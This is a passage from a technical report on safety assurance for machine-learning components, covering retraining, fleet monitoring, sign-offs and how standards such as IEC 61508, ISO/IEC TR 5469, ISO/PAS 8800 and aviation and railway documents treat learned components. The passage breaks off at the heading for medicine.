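| System | Hazard analysis and DSRs | Still valid, unless the new images reveal something the analysts missed |
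| System | Braking distances | Still valid |
| System | Tests of the complete car | Repeat, because the networks may react differently |
| ML | Data report | Check the new images and labels, then recalculate the balance between groups |
| ML | Confidence and anomaly thresholds | Choose again |
| ML | Verification results | Repeat in full, for every group |
| Software | Static analysis of the code | Still valid |
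| Software | Worst-case running time | Still valid if the network's structure and the processor are the same |
| Software | Number ranges, and comparison of trained and deployed networks | Repeat, because both depend on the parameters |

Because retraining changes parameters throughout a network, adding images of road workers to the training data could make the detector worse at finding children. The developers should run the old and new detectors on the same images. If the old one misses 40 people in 1,000 and the new one misses 30, the new one is better on average. But 25 of those 30 may be people the old detector found, and safety engineers need to examine those cases.

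The verification data must change too. Once pictures of a road worker are in the training set, the test team can no longer use them to check how the detector handles unfamiliar people, so it needs pictures of other workers in other clothes.

Frequent releases also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose every new model falls just short of a requirement, and a test wrongly passes such a model one time in 20. Over 52 weekly releases with fresh test images, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

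1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 percent

To keep the yearly chance of a wrong pass at 5 percent, each weekly test could wrongly pass a model only about once in 1,000 times. To test for a limit of 5 percent misses in one group of pedestrians, the team would then need about 135 independent cases without a miss instead of 60. The company could instead retrain every week but release only four times a year, which would reduce the yearly chance of a wrong pass to about 19 percent even with the original test.

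Before it trains anything, the team must go back to the hazard analysis for changes such as an extension to night driving, a new kind of road user, or a decision to let the steering system use the detector's output. It must also do so if an assumption fails, for example if drivers stop watching the road because they trust the brake. A higher miss rate for a known group may need only better data, but an accident sequence that nobody listed means the DSRs themselves may be incomplete.

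SafeScrum, which Norwegian researchers developed for software under IEC 61508, is one way to combine frequent changes with safety work. It adapts Scrum, a method in which programmers work in short cycles called sprints. Hazard analysis and final safety validation stay outside the sprints, safety requirements have their own task list, and engineers analyse the impact of each change. This suits the brake's conventional code but suits model training less well, because nobody can promise that a model will meet its DSR by the end of a sprint, and the impact of retraining has no clear boundary.

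### Monitoring the car in service

Test results reflect conditions at the time the images were collected. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) therefore calls for continuous monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs to detect drift, a gradual shift in the data distribution. It also finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

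A safety performance indicator makes monitoring more precise by tying a measurement to a claim in the safety case. For the brake, the company might track needless emergency stops per 10,000 km, or the share of radar objects that the camera network accepts and the anomaly detector rejects. Crossing an indicator's threshold casts doubt on a particular goal. For example, an unusual rise in rejections near roadworks would cast doubt on goal 3.

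Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the system has no record of them. Engineers can instead count how often a driver brakes hard for a person the system missed. Suppose this normally happens twice a week across the fleet, and engineers investigate whenever they count six or more cases in a week. If the events are independent, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 60 weeks. If an update triples the true rate, the engineers have a 55 percent chance of noticing in the first week and an 80 percent chance of noticing by the end of the second.

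Someone must then act on the result. Chen and colleagues place incident analysis, change management and field updates after monitoring, and their change management includes updating the safety case. The company also needs a tested way to restore the previous model and its safety case.

### Signatures and disagreements

Each signature should come from someone with the knowledge to judge the claim and the authority to reject it. One workable division for the emergency brake would be:

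| Record | Who prepares it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and DSRs | Safety engineers and driving experts | The safety lead; the ML lead confirms that developers can measure each DSR |
| Data report and trained model | ML developers | The ML lead |
| Verification report | A separate test team | The test lead |
| Code analysis and network comparison | Software specialists | The software lead |
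| Safety case | Safety engineers | The safety lead, after an independent assessor's review |
| Decision to release | The product manager | A named executive, who also accepts the remaining doubts |

This separation can easily weaken, as it did in SMIRK. The engineering company Semcon led the ML development with support from the research institute RISE, and another company, Infotiv, led the verification. But in the final meeting on the system tests, three people from Semcon and RISE decided that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main ML safety requirements. Borg and colleagues also found that industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

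Disagreements between safety engineers and ML developers often begin with terminology. SMIRK's developers counted a detection as a false positive if the predicted box around a person overlapped too little with the correct box. Their colleagues asked how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, since braking would be the right response. The team eventually kept "false positive" for the model and used "ghost braking" for the car.

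Other disagreements leave only indirect signs, such as an assumption where a test should be, or a threshold that changes between the specification and the results. SMIRK's change from 99 to 97 percent may be a mistake or the outcome of a long discussion, and a reader cannot tell which. The record should give the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the names of those who agreed and objected. If an objection remains, the team can record it in the safety case as a defeater.

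Reviews can also reveal an unspoken disagreement. The SMIRK team used capture-recapture, a method from the study of animal populations, to estimate how much work remained after its document inspections. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 of them, so about five remain. If only two problems appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 150. The document may have that many problems, but when one reviewer is a safety engineer and the other an ML developer, they may be looking for different things. They should compare their lists before either signs.

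## Integrity levels and the general industrial standards

A company's suppliers, customers and assessors need to know in advance how much safety work each part of a system requires. In industrial engineering, the usual guide is the safety integrity level.

### How IEC 61508 grades techniques

For software, the SIL determines which methods IEC 61508 recommends. Part 3 lists them in tables by development phase, from writing requirements to modifying the finished program.

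Test coverage has four measures: calling every function, executing every statement, taking every branch and satisfying MC/DC. Each measure includes the ones before it, so tests that take every branch also execute every statement. McDermid and Jia note that the required coverage becomes stricter as the SIL rises.

Most other rows have no such logical order. Nobody can deduce, for instance, that a coding standard removes more risk than a design review. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, IEC states that the standard's requirements against systematic faults rest on "experience and judgement". Even so, a developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target, which at SIL 3 is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

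### Why ML techniques resist ranking

McDermid and Jia thought that SILs might still work at the software layer but doubted that they could at the ML layer. Ashmore and colleagues had listed several methods for achieving some of the lifecycle desiderata, but McDermid and Jia saw no obvious way to rank them by how much risk each removes.

Suppose the warehouse detector misses crouching people. Its developers could photograph more of them, generate synthetic images, penalise those misses more heavily in training or combine several networks. More photographs may help a lot if the data contain only 50 crouching people, but hardly at all if the data already contain 50,000. Combining networks helps only if they make different mistakes. The best ranking of these methods depends on the project, so a standards committee cannot set it in a table.

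McDermid and Jia suggested that the safety and AI communities may have a long way to go before SILs can work for machine learning, or that the concept may not suit machine learning. They also wanted standards writers to reconsider why SILs exist, since engineers had introduced them for practical reasons, "as much to manage cost as safety".

### Keeping the levels or dropping them

Managing cost is a good reason to keep SILs. Without them, a company would have to apply the most expensive methods to every component or negotiate the effort for each one from scratch. SILs also give a common language to people who will never read each other's analyses. A factory owner who needs a SIL 2 emergency stop can ask the makers of the camera, the controller and the brake for parts suited to that level.

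Under IEC's 2025 draft, a safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a whole safety function, so part of a function has no final SIL. The part's supplier can instead claim a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for confidence that the part's systematic faults are under control. A safety manual accompanies the claim and states the conditions of use. This could suit a learned component well, since the manual could specify the camera, the operating domain and the groups of people in the verification data.

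Defenders of SILs can also point out that the existing grades for software techniques rest on judgement. If standards writers refuse to grade ML techniques until someone measures how much risk each removes, they hold machine learning to a stricter rule than ordinary software.

The best reply is that engineers can base their judgement of conventional safety software on decades of watching it in service, but they have a much shorter record for trained networks, and the techniques change quickly. IEC published the standard's second edition in 2010 and was still voting on the third in November 2026. A list of recommended training methods written in 2010 would have been badly out of date long before then. Such a list could also do harm, because under the standard's logic a developer who followed it could claim a failure rate that nobody had tested.

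A list of techniques would also leave out much of what determines a detector's performance. SMIRK's trouble with the road worker probably came from its training data. Two teams could use the same recommended methods on different images and produce detectors with very different blind spots.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a table of ML techniques ranked by SIL, at least for now. A team could still use the SIL at the ML layer to decide how much evidence it needs and how independent its reviewers should be.

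### Grading the evidence instead

To show with 95 percent confidence that a safety function that seldom has to act is within the failure limit for its level, testers need about 30 independent tests without a failure at SIL 1, 300 at SIL 2, 3,000 at SIL 3 and 30,000 at SIL 4. These figures apply to the complete function and assume that the tests resemble real use. When that many tests are impractical, engineers should rely less on the learned component and more on the rest of the system.

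An annex to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, uses a different kind of grading, based on levels of effort for connecting training data to the hazard analysis. At the low level, developers record the main causes of a possible loss of safety and design the data to reflect them. At the middle level, they also analyse risks across the whole system and document the results. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition of the report.

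Like the rows for test coverage, these levels have a clear order because the middle level includes the work of the low one. They grade how thorough the work is and leave the choice of training method open. But the middle level specifies only "a certain level of engineering coverage", so an assessor would still have to decide how much analysis is enough. The annex is also informative, meaning it is not binding.

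### Technology classes and usage levels

The main part of TR 5469 takes a different approach. It sorts AI technology by how far engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it, which gives three software technology classes:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the technology with existing standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest.
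- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a suitable set of additional methods.

A learned component can belong to class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. A formula with three learned weights might qualify, but a neural network's parameters are usually too complex to check this way.

One product can also contain more than one class. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are class I because engineers can review them under IEC 61508, but the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. The boundary between the libraries and the network is in much the same place as the one between York's software and ML layers.

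The second scale describes how a system uses the technology. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A detector that stops the robot arm |
| A2 | It is part of a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | A program that warns staff about a worn brake |
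| B1 | Engineers use it only in development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the arm's stopping code |
| B2 | Engineers use it only in development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner that determines how often the arm moves near people |
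| D | It is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A program on a separate computer that forecasts orders |

The engineer's next step depends on both the technology's class and its usage level. Existing standards are sufficient for class I technology and for any technology at level D. For class II at levels A1 to C, the engineer has to put together an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing standards and additional methods. Class III at those levels has no known solution, so the engineer has to change the technology or isolate it from the safety function.

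The classification table also limits levels A1 to C to systems that finish learning before they enter service. The text is less strict, advising engineers to consider "very carefully" any system that keeps learning in service before using it at those levels.

The scheme is more useful for finding obstacles than for deciding how much work to do. For class II, the table contains the same phrase at every level from A1 to C. A note states that the requirements will differ between levels, but doesn't specify by how much. The scheme doesn't include the SIL either. TR 5469 treats the required level of safety as independent of the technology, so an emergency stop that must meet SIL 2 must still meet it when its designers add a neural network.

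### Three systems in a warehouse

One worked example in TR 5469 is an automated truck that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to objects. Conventional software turns this estimate into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if something is too close. TR 5469 places the network at usage level A1, because it contributes to an automatic decision, and in class II, because suitable additional methods exist. Engineers can validate the conventional parts under existing standards.

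Suppose the truck also has a program that estimates brake wear from temperature, motor current and stopping time. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and warns maintenance staff when the total is too high. This diagnostic program belongs at usage level A2. It could be class I if engineers check the three weights against what they know about brakes. They would have to reassess the usage level if the truck's safety came to depend on the warning, since TR 5469 allows a diagnostic function's assessment to change with its role.

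A robot arm in the same warehouse has a planner that keeps learning faster ways to stack boxes. A conventional light barrier stops the arm when someone comes near. The planner is outside this safety function, but it is level C because it may learn to work closer to the aisle, and the barrier would then have to act more often. The planner's behaviour can change after every test, so the cautious choice is class III.

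TR 5469 offers no accepted way to use a class III planner at level C, so the solution is a design change at the system layer. The engineers could stop the learning before delivery and look for class II methods. They could also use conventional limits to keep the arm away from the aisle, then argue that the planner can no longer affect the barrier and belongs at level D.

| System | Usage level | Class | What the engineer does |
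|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's distance network | A1 | II | Combines existing standards with additional methods |
| Brake-wear formula | A2 | I | Applies existing standards |
| Planner that keeps learning | C | Probably III | Stops the learning or isolates the planner |

The line between classes II and III depends on what the assessor accepts as a suitable method. TR 5469 puts a car's camera network in class II and lists seven properties it needs, including robustness and the ability to cope with unfamiliar scenes. But the published analysis works through only one of them, whether developers can specify what the network should do. Two competent teams could disagree about whether the methods for the other six are suitable.

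### From a property to an acceptance criterion

For class II technology, engineers can use TR 5469's three-stage realization principle. The stages are data acquisition, "knowledge induction" (which includes training) and the processing that produces outputs. They describe how an AI system comes to function and are not a project timetable.

At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want and break each one into practical topics. They then find methods for each topic and use them to set acceptance criteria. These criteria feed into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example in a safety case.

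The analysis of the car's camera network shows most of these steps. The property is that developers can specify the network's task, the stage is training, and one of the topics is how people label the images. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random 10 percent of the images, so the team can measure how closely the markings agree.

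TR 5469 does not give a threshold, so the engineers have to set one. They might require the markings to differ by no more than three pixels in 98 percent of images (these figures are invented). To justify three pixels, they would have to calculate how far such an error could move the car within its lane. The three stages help them organise this work, but the threshold has to come from the hazard analysis.

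### Old techniques, new components

TR 5469 also goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row. It distinguishes libraries, which do the same job in any product, from the trained model, which depends on the application. The table gives a selection.

| Technique in IEC 61508 | Interpretation for AI technology |
|---|---|
| Coding standards and language subsets | Suitable for libraries, but very difficult to apply to models |
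| Structural test coverage | Possible for libraries and the code that describes a model, but less informative than for ordinary code |
| Limit on module size | Count parameters, nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Probabilistic testing | Suitable if engineers define a target probability and a systematic test set |
| Formal verification | Possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system |
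| Stateless design, in which a program stores nothing between inputs | Not appropriate |
| Impact analysis before a change | Suitable, but engineers should also plan for model changes in advance |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | Under review for future editions |

For most of the other techniques, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition states only that they also apply to AI technology. This looks more optimistic than Salay and colleagues' findings on ISO 26262. Much of the difference is probably because the annex mainly covers class I elements such as libraries, while Salay and colleagues considered the learned component itself.

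The annex also omits the columns that give a recommendation for each SIL. An engineer can learn from it that a limit on module size might become a limit on layers, but not whether that limit matters more at SIL 3 than at SIL 1. McDermid and Jia's question about ranking therefore remains unanswered for every technique that needs a new interpretation.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

National committees voted on drafts of Parts 1 and 3 of the new edition in May 2025. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, according to its project record. IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3. Its entry for Part 1 then still listed the new edition as in development and didn't give the result of the vote. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps revise such standards, gives early 2027 as the expected publication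 date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

The 2025 draft of Part 1 uses the classes from TR 5469 to define its scope. It applies to class I software as it stands, but to class II software only together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not mention class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class.

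The hardware note makes sense because a processor can fail at random whatever program it runs. But the note could mislead buyers. A supplier might truthfully advertise that its detector runs on hardware suitable for SIL 3, even if the network misses one pedestrian in ten.

The draft scope of Part 3 is harder to interpret. In IEC's wording, the relevant item begins with "Does apply" and names class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. Part 3 may cover all three classes, or the editors may have left out the words "does not apply". The item's clause numbers also differ from those in Part 1 for the same definitions, which suggests unfinished editing. The summary of changes to the final Part 3 does not mention AI, so users will need to compare the scope clauses of the two published parts before relying on either for class III software.

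Some of the other changes could help ML projects indirectly. IEC lists new requirements for development tools and for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change. Part 3 covers both the software inside a safety-related system and the software used to build it, so these requirements might apply to the scripts and libraries that train a network. The new edition also keeps graded techniques for conventional software. In the draft, engineers choose them according to the systematic capability they need.

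In 2025, IEC proposed keeping Part 1 unchanged only until 2028, when the committee can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. If the rules on AI cause problems, users may not have to wait another 16 years for a revision.

### The three parts of TS 22440

TS 22440 is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard but, unlike TR 5469, can contain requirements. It has three parts:

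| Part | Content | Recorded progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

The registration date for Part 1 comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and the date for Part 2 comes from ISO/IEC's matching entry. ISO/IEC lists Part 3 at a later stage. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

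According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards for their field. The British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same topics, including methods and system architectures. Part 3 applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

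BSI also reports that a joint working group of experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 is writing the series. McDermid and Jia called for this kind of collaboration in 2020.

If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before Part 1 of TS 22440, a company with a class II detector would have a standard that applies only in combination with unpublished requirements. The company would then have to agree on interim requirements with its assessor, perhaps based on TR 5469.

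### Where the SIL would apply

Together, the drafts give a partial answer to the question McDermid and Jia raised in 2020.

| Item | Position in the 2025 drafts |
|---|---|
| Complete safety function | Has a SIL |
| Hardware that runs the model | Engineers can apply SILs, whatever the software's class |
| Class I software | Engineers use techniques graded by systematic capability |
| Class II software | IEC 61508 applies together with TS 22440 |
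| Class III software | Part 1 does not include it; Part 3 is unclear |

For class I software, the drafts confirm McDermid and Jia's expectation that techniques graded by integrity level could remain in use at the software layer. Whether this also holds for most neural networks depends on the first part of TS 22440. Its published summary says it will include requirements on methods and techniques, but not whether these will vary with the SIL.

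If they vary, the working group will need to explain the order, with far less experience to draw on than the writers of the original tables had. If they don't, a detector that protects against a bruise could need as much work as one that protects against a death, unless engineers scale the evidence themselves.

Under either choice, it remains unclear what compliance would prove. The draft of IEC 61508 lets a developer who meets every requirement treat the numerical target as achieved. If the same rule covers class II software, a company could use its compliance with TS 22440 to claim a SIL 2 failure rate for a function that relies on a neural network. An assessor should accept that claim only with separate test evidence for the network, because the new requirements will have no service record to support it.

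## Standards for vehicles, aircraft, railways and medicine

McDermid and Jia argued that future standards should rest on their three layers. One can test this claim by sorting each industry's documents by layer and checking what they require engineers to pass from one layer to the next. Carmakers have a published document for the ML layer, aircraft makers have one in draft, and railway and medical companies have mostly general guidance.

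### Three documents for one car

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults. Under the standard, engineers analyze the vehicle's hazards and use the analysis to set requirements for its systems. ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies when nothing has broken. Together, the two standards cover the system layer, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers the software layer.

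ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, provides the middle layer. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. This one extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. In an August 2024 draft, ISO said it was adapting Parts 4 (systems), 6 (software) and 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262. An annex listed the gaps in Parts 4 and 6 for machine learning.

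The PAS depends on the layer above it for hazard and risk analysis, which ISO treats as vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specialised documents. ISO also declined to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so each project has to build its own safety argument. McDermid and Jia had similar doubts about ranking ML techniques by integrity level.

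The ISO PAS focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as a program that labels training images automatically.

### Where one document hands over to another

One clause of the PAS maps the document's levels of abstraction onto those of ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 22989, the standard vocabulary for AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains which document applies to which part of a vehicle. The examples in the table come from a car's pedestrian emergency brake.

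| Part of the vehicle | Example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vehicle function, or "item" | Pedestrian emergency braking | ISO 26262 |
| Element without AI | Brake controller | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | The detector with its input and output processing | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component that is not a model | The program that scales the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | The trained network and its parameters | ISO/PAS 8800 |

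A function that relies on cameras or radar also needs ISO 21448. These levels divide the car into parts, unlike York's layers, which divide the engineering work. The scaling program shows the difference, because it belongs to the AI system but falls under ISO 26262. If it uses the wrong limits, the network receives distorted images, and an assessor who examined only the network would miss the cause.

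ISO 26262 and the PAS each cover part of York's software layer. ISO 26262 still covers ordinary coding faults in the inference program, while a separate clause of the PAS, on confidence in AI development frameworks, covers the libraries and tools that train the model.

### Requirements down, insufficiencies up

In January 2025, a month after the PAS appeared, the British standards body BSI published a worked example by Richard Hawkins of the University of York. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out the steps behind the 95 percent detection requirement for York's stop-sign detector:

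1. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles.
2. They use the number of signs the car should meet in that distance to find the permitted chance of missing any one sign.
3. They work out how many camera frames must show the sign and how far away the car must notice it, given its speed and brakes.

Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, so a reader cannot check that 95 percent follows from it. The requirement on false alarms is also ambiguous. When no sign is present, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This must mean that the detector reports no sign in more than 99 percent of such frames, but read literally, it allows a false alarm in 98 percent of them.

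Developers must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system falls short of its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space. They record each known insufficiency and the conditions in which it occurs. If the detector fails in thick fog, for example, the system engineers can add a sensor or exclude thick fog from the operating domain. McDermid and Jia drew this feedback loop as an arrow between their top two layers, and the PAS requires it for conformity.

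The link to the software layer is less direct. Developers must identify how the computer they train on differs from the one in the car and evaluate whether the differences affect safety. They have to meet ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk. The PAS also includes four ways of choosing test cases, such as boundary values and educated guesses about likely errors, that come from the software part of that standard.

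Hawkins's treatment of data is less convincing. One requirement calls for an equal number of images of every sign in the UK regulations. The data set has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. Removing the signs that Britain does not use makes the remaining images relevant, but it doesn't add the British signs that are missing. The team also used generative AI to add rain and glare, and checked random samples of the results. ISO offers no specific guidelines for this kind of AI-based tool, so the team had to decide how many samples were enough.

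### A hazard with no integrity level

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). These ratings determine an ASIL from A to D, or "quality management" (QM) if the risk is too low for any ASIL. Many teams then treat a QM component as irrelevant to safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this is a mistake for learned components.

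Engineers at Qualcomm give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for one, the system might offer hands-off driving there, and the car could leave its lane. The engineers rated severity and controllability at 2 on scales that run to 3, and exposure at 2 out of 4. Under ISO 26262, these ratings give a classification of QM. If drivers were often in that situation, the same event would be classified as ASIL B.

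ISO 21448, by contrast, requires a closer look at the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare the situation. For their example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high and use the PAS to derive nine requirements on the component. So even with a low rating under one standard, a team still needs to apply the other two documents.

The nine requirements have illustrative figures, some of which conflict. One requirement sets a minimum of 99 percent correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. Another requires the component to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, five a second adds up to 180,000 in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows only one.

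At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 km, while the example target for the whole system is no more than one undesired event in a million kilometres. Safeguards elsewhere in the car would therefore have to stop all but one in 1,000 of the component's errors from causing such an event. The ML developers cannot provide those safeguards, so the requirement has to go back to the system layer.

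### Estimating the charge in a battery

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried ISO 26262 and the PAS together on a network that estimates an electric car's state of charge, or how full its battery is. A car that underestimates the state of charge may overcharge the battery, which in the worst case overheats uncontrollably and releases gas into the cabin. The estimator uses no cameras or radar, so the team did not need ISO 21448.

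The network had been trained in earlier research, on only six discharge cycles. It reads voltage, current and temperature, and makes one estimate from every 300 time steps. The team added faults to the inputs to see how much the estimates changed. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of each 64-bit number, which gives 372 combinations of input, bit and fixed value.

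The effect of a fault depended heavily on the digit's position. A computer stores such a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a string of further digits. Fixing digit 11, in the exponent, at 1 turns 0.4 into 1.6, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 to which the inputs had been scaled. Fixing digit 3 at 0 turns 0.75 into almost 0. Faults in the later digits had much less effect.

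| Input | Size of the errors | Where a digit fixed at 1 had the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest | Digit 11, below about 44% charge |
| Current | Middle | Digit 12, above about 72.6% charge |
| Temperature | Smallest | Digit 12, below 32.9% charge |

Fixing a digit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature fault changed the network's estimates least. Engineers could not have predicted this from the inputs alone, because the network weights them differently. This is good evidence that engineers should test the network as well as its sensors.

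The experiment provides less evidence about the hazard. The dangerous estimates are those that are too low, but the published measures record only the size of each error, not its direction. The test data also cover discharging, whereas overcharging happens when the car is plugged in. Skoglund and colleagues reply that a low estimate at the end of a drive can carry over into the next charge. Real sensors also usually fail by freezing or drifting, not by getting one digit wrong in a 64-digit number.

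A conventional check in front of the network could easily catch some of the faults, such as a value of 1.6, which is outside the permitted range. A value near zero would pass that check, and catching it would require comparing it with other readings. The code for these checks belongs to the software layer under ISO 26262, even though the weakness is in the model.

Skoglund and colleagues propose a "safety cage", a conventional monitor that blocks the network's estimate when voltage or temperature suggests danger. They see it as a natural boundary between ISO 26262, which would cover the monitor, and the PAS, which would cover the network. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, the network still has some safety requirements of its own. They left testing the monitor to future work. That testing should start with the voltage sensor, because voltage faults caused the largest errors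 and a monitor that reads the same sensor could fail at the same time as the network.

### UL 4600 and the next ISO series

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, addresses the layers in a single document. It requires one safety case for the whole product and lists the subjects the case must address, including machine learning, software tools and operation in service. Companies choose their own methods and performance limits, and an independent assessor examines the result. UL 4600 can help a team notice a subject it has forgotten, but it helps less with deciding how to divide the work.

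ISO is turning the PAS into a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will cover general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Later parts can add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. The listings give 7 October 2026 as the registration date for both projects, which may be a planned date. Part 1 was still a preliminary proposal in March.

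The German standards body DIN also lists two technical reports as under way, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, both with a start date of 2 June 2026. The report on metrics could be the more useful, because the PAS leaves each project to justify its own thresholds.

### Aircraft

Aviation standards separated system work from software work long before anyone proposed a layer for machine learning. Under ARP4754, engineers assess what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed and assign the function a development assurance level, from A for a catastrophic failure to E for one with no effect on safety. Developers follow DO-178C for the software that carries out the function, and they must meet more objectives at the stricter levels.

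Information also passes back up. In DO-178C, a "derived requirement" is one that software developers add and can't trace to a higher-level requirement, such as how often a program reads a sensor. They must send it to the system engineers, who check whether it affects safety. York's derived safety requirements (DSRs) pass down from the hazard analysis to the component, so a team that uses both documents should define "derived" at the start.

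The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to the middle layer "learning assurance". Applicants have to justify their data, control the training, and show that the model works on new inputs. EASA draws the process as a W. The first half covers training and checking the model, and the second covers turning it into a program for the aircraft and checking it again. Valot and colleagues' comparison of their helicopter network with its trained original belongs to the second half. Conventional system and software work continues alongside this process.

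EASA wrote its learning assurance material as guidance. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE are preparing an industry standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. If the standard appears in the form its committee has planned, aviation will match York's model more closely than any other sector here, with ARP4754 above the new standard and DO-178C below it.

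The boundary between software requirements and requirements on the learned component will need care. Valot and colleagues treated the high-level software requirements and the learned component's requirements as identical. That was workable for a network that estimates one number, but it may be harder for a camera system, because DO-178C calls for programmers to start from written requirements, and most of what the network should recognise is in its training images instead.

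Guidance on reinforcement learning will take longer. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps in ED-324 for this kind of learning, due on 30 June 2027. Supporting information and use cases are due the same day. McDermid and Jia built their own example with reinforcement learning, so ED-324 would at first be incomplete for an aviation company that wanted to repeat it.

In describing its task, the working group also makes the doubtful claim that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, are "fundamentally non-deterministic". Training involves chance, but a network with frozen parameters can give repeatable outputs, as Valot and colleagues confirmed on most platforms with a bit-for-bit comparison.

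### Railways

European railway engineers work mainly with three standards: EN 50126 for the reliability and safety of the whole system over its life, EN 50129 for the safety case for signalling equipment, and EN 50716 for software. EN 50716 replaced two earlier standards in 2023 and grades techniques by SIL. Railways therefore have well-established standards for the system and software layers.

Railways also have a good way of passing the limits of a piece of equipment on to the larger system. The equipment's safety case lists conditions its user must respect, such as a maximum speed or an inspection interval. If a tram's learned detector for people on the track has been tested only in daylight, its supplier could make daylight one of these conditions. The operator would then have to keep the tram out of service at night, or provide another safeguard and justify it in the safety case for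 the whole tramway.

None of the three standards focuses on training data or the verification of a learned component. A draft amendment to EN 50716 dates from 2026, but a software standard is poorly suited to these subjects. It could control the scripts that train the tram's detector and the program that runs the detector, but deciding which people, clothing and weather the images must include starts from the hazard analysis, which belongs under EN 50126. An amendment limited to software would need a clear link to that analysis.

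The University of York reports that it has written detailed guidance on AI for railways and supports the development of railway standards, but it does not name any standard that resulted.

### Medicine

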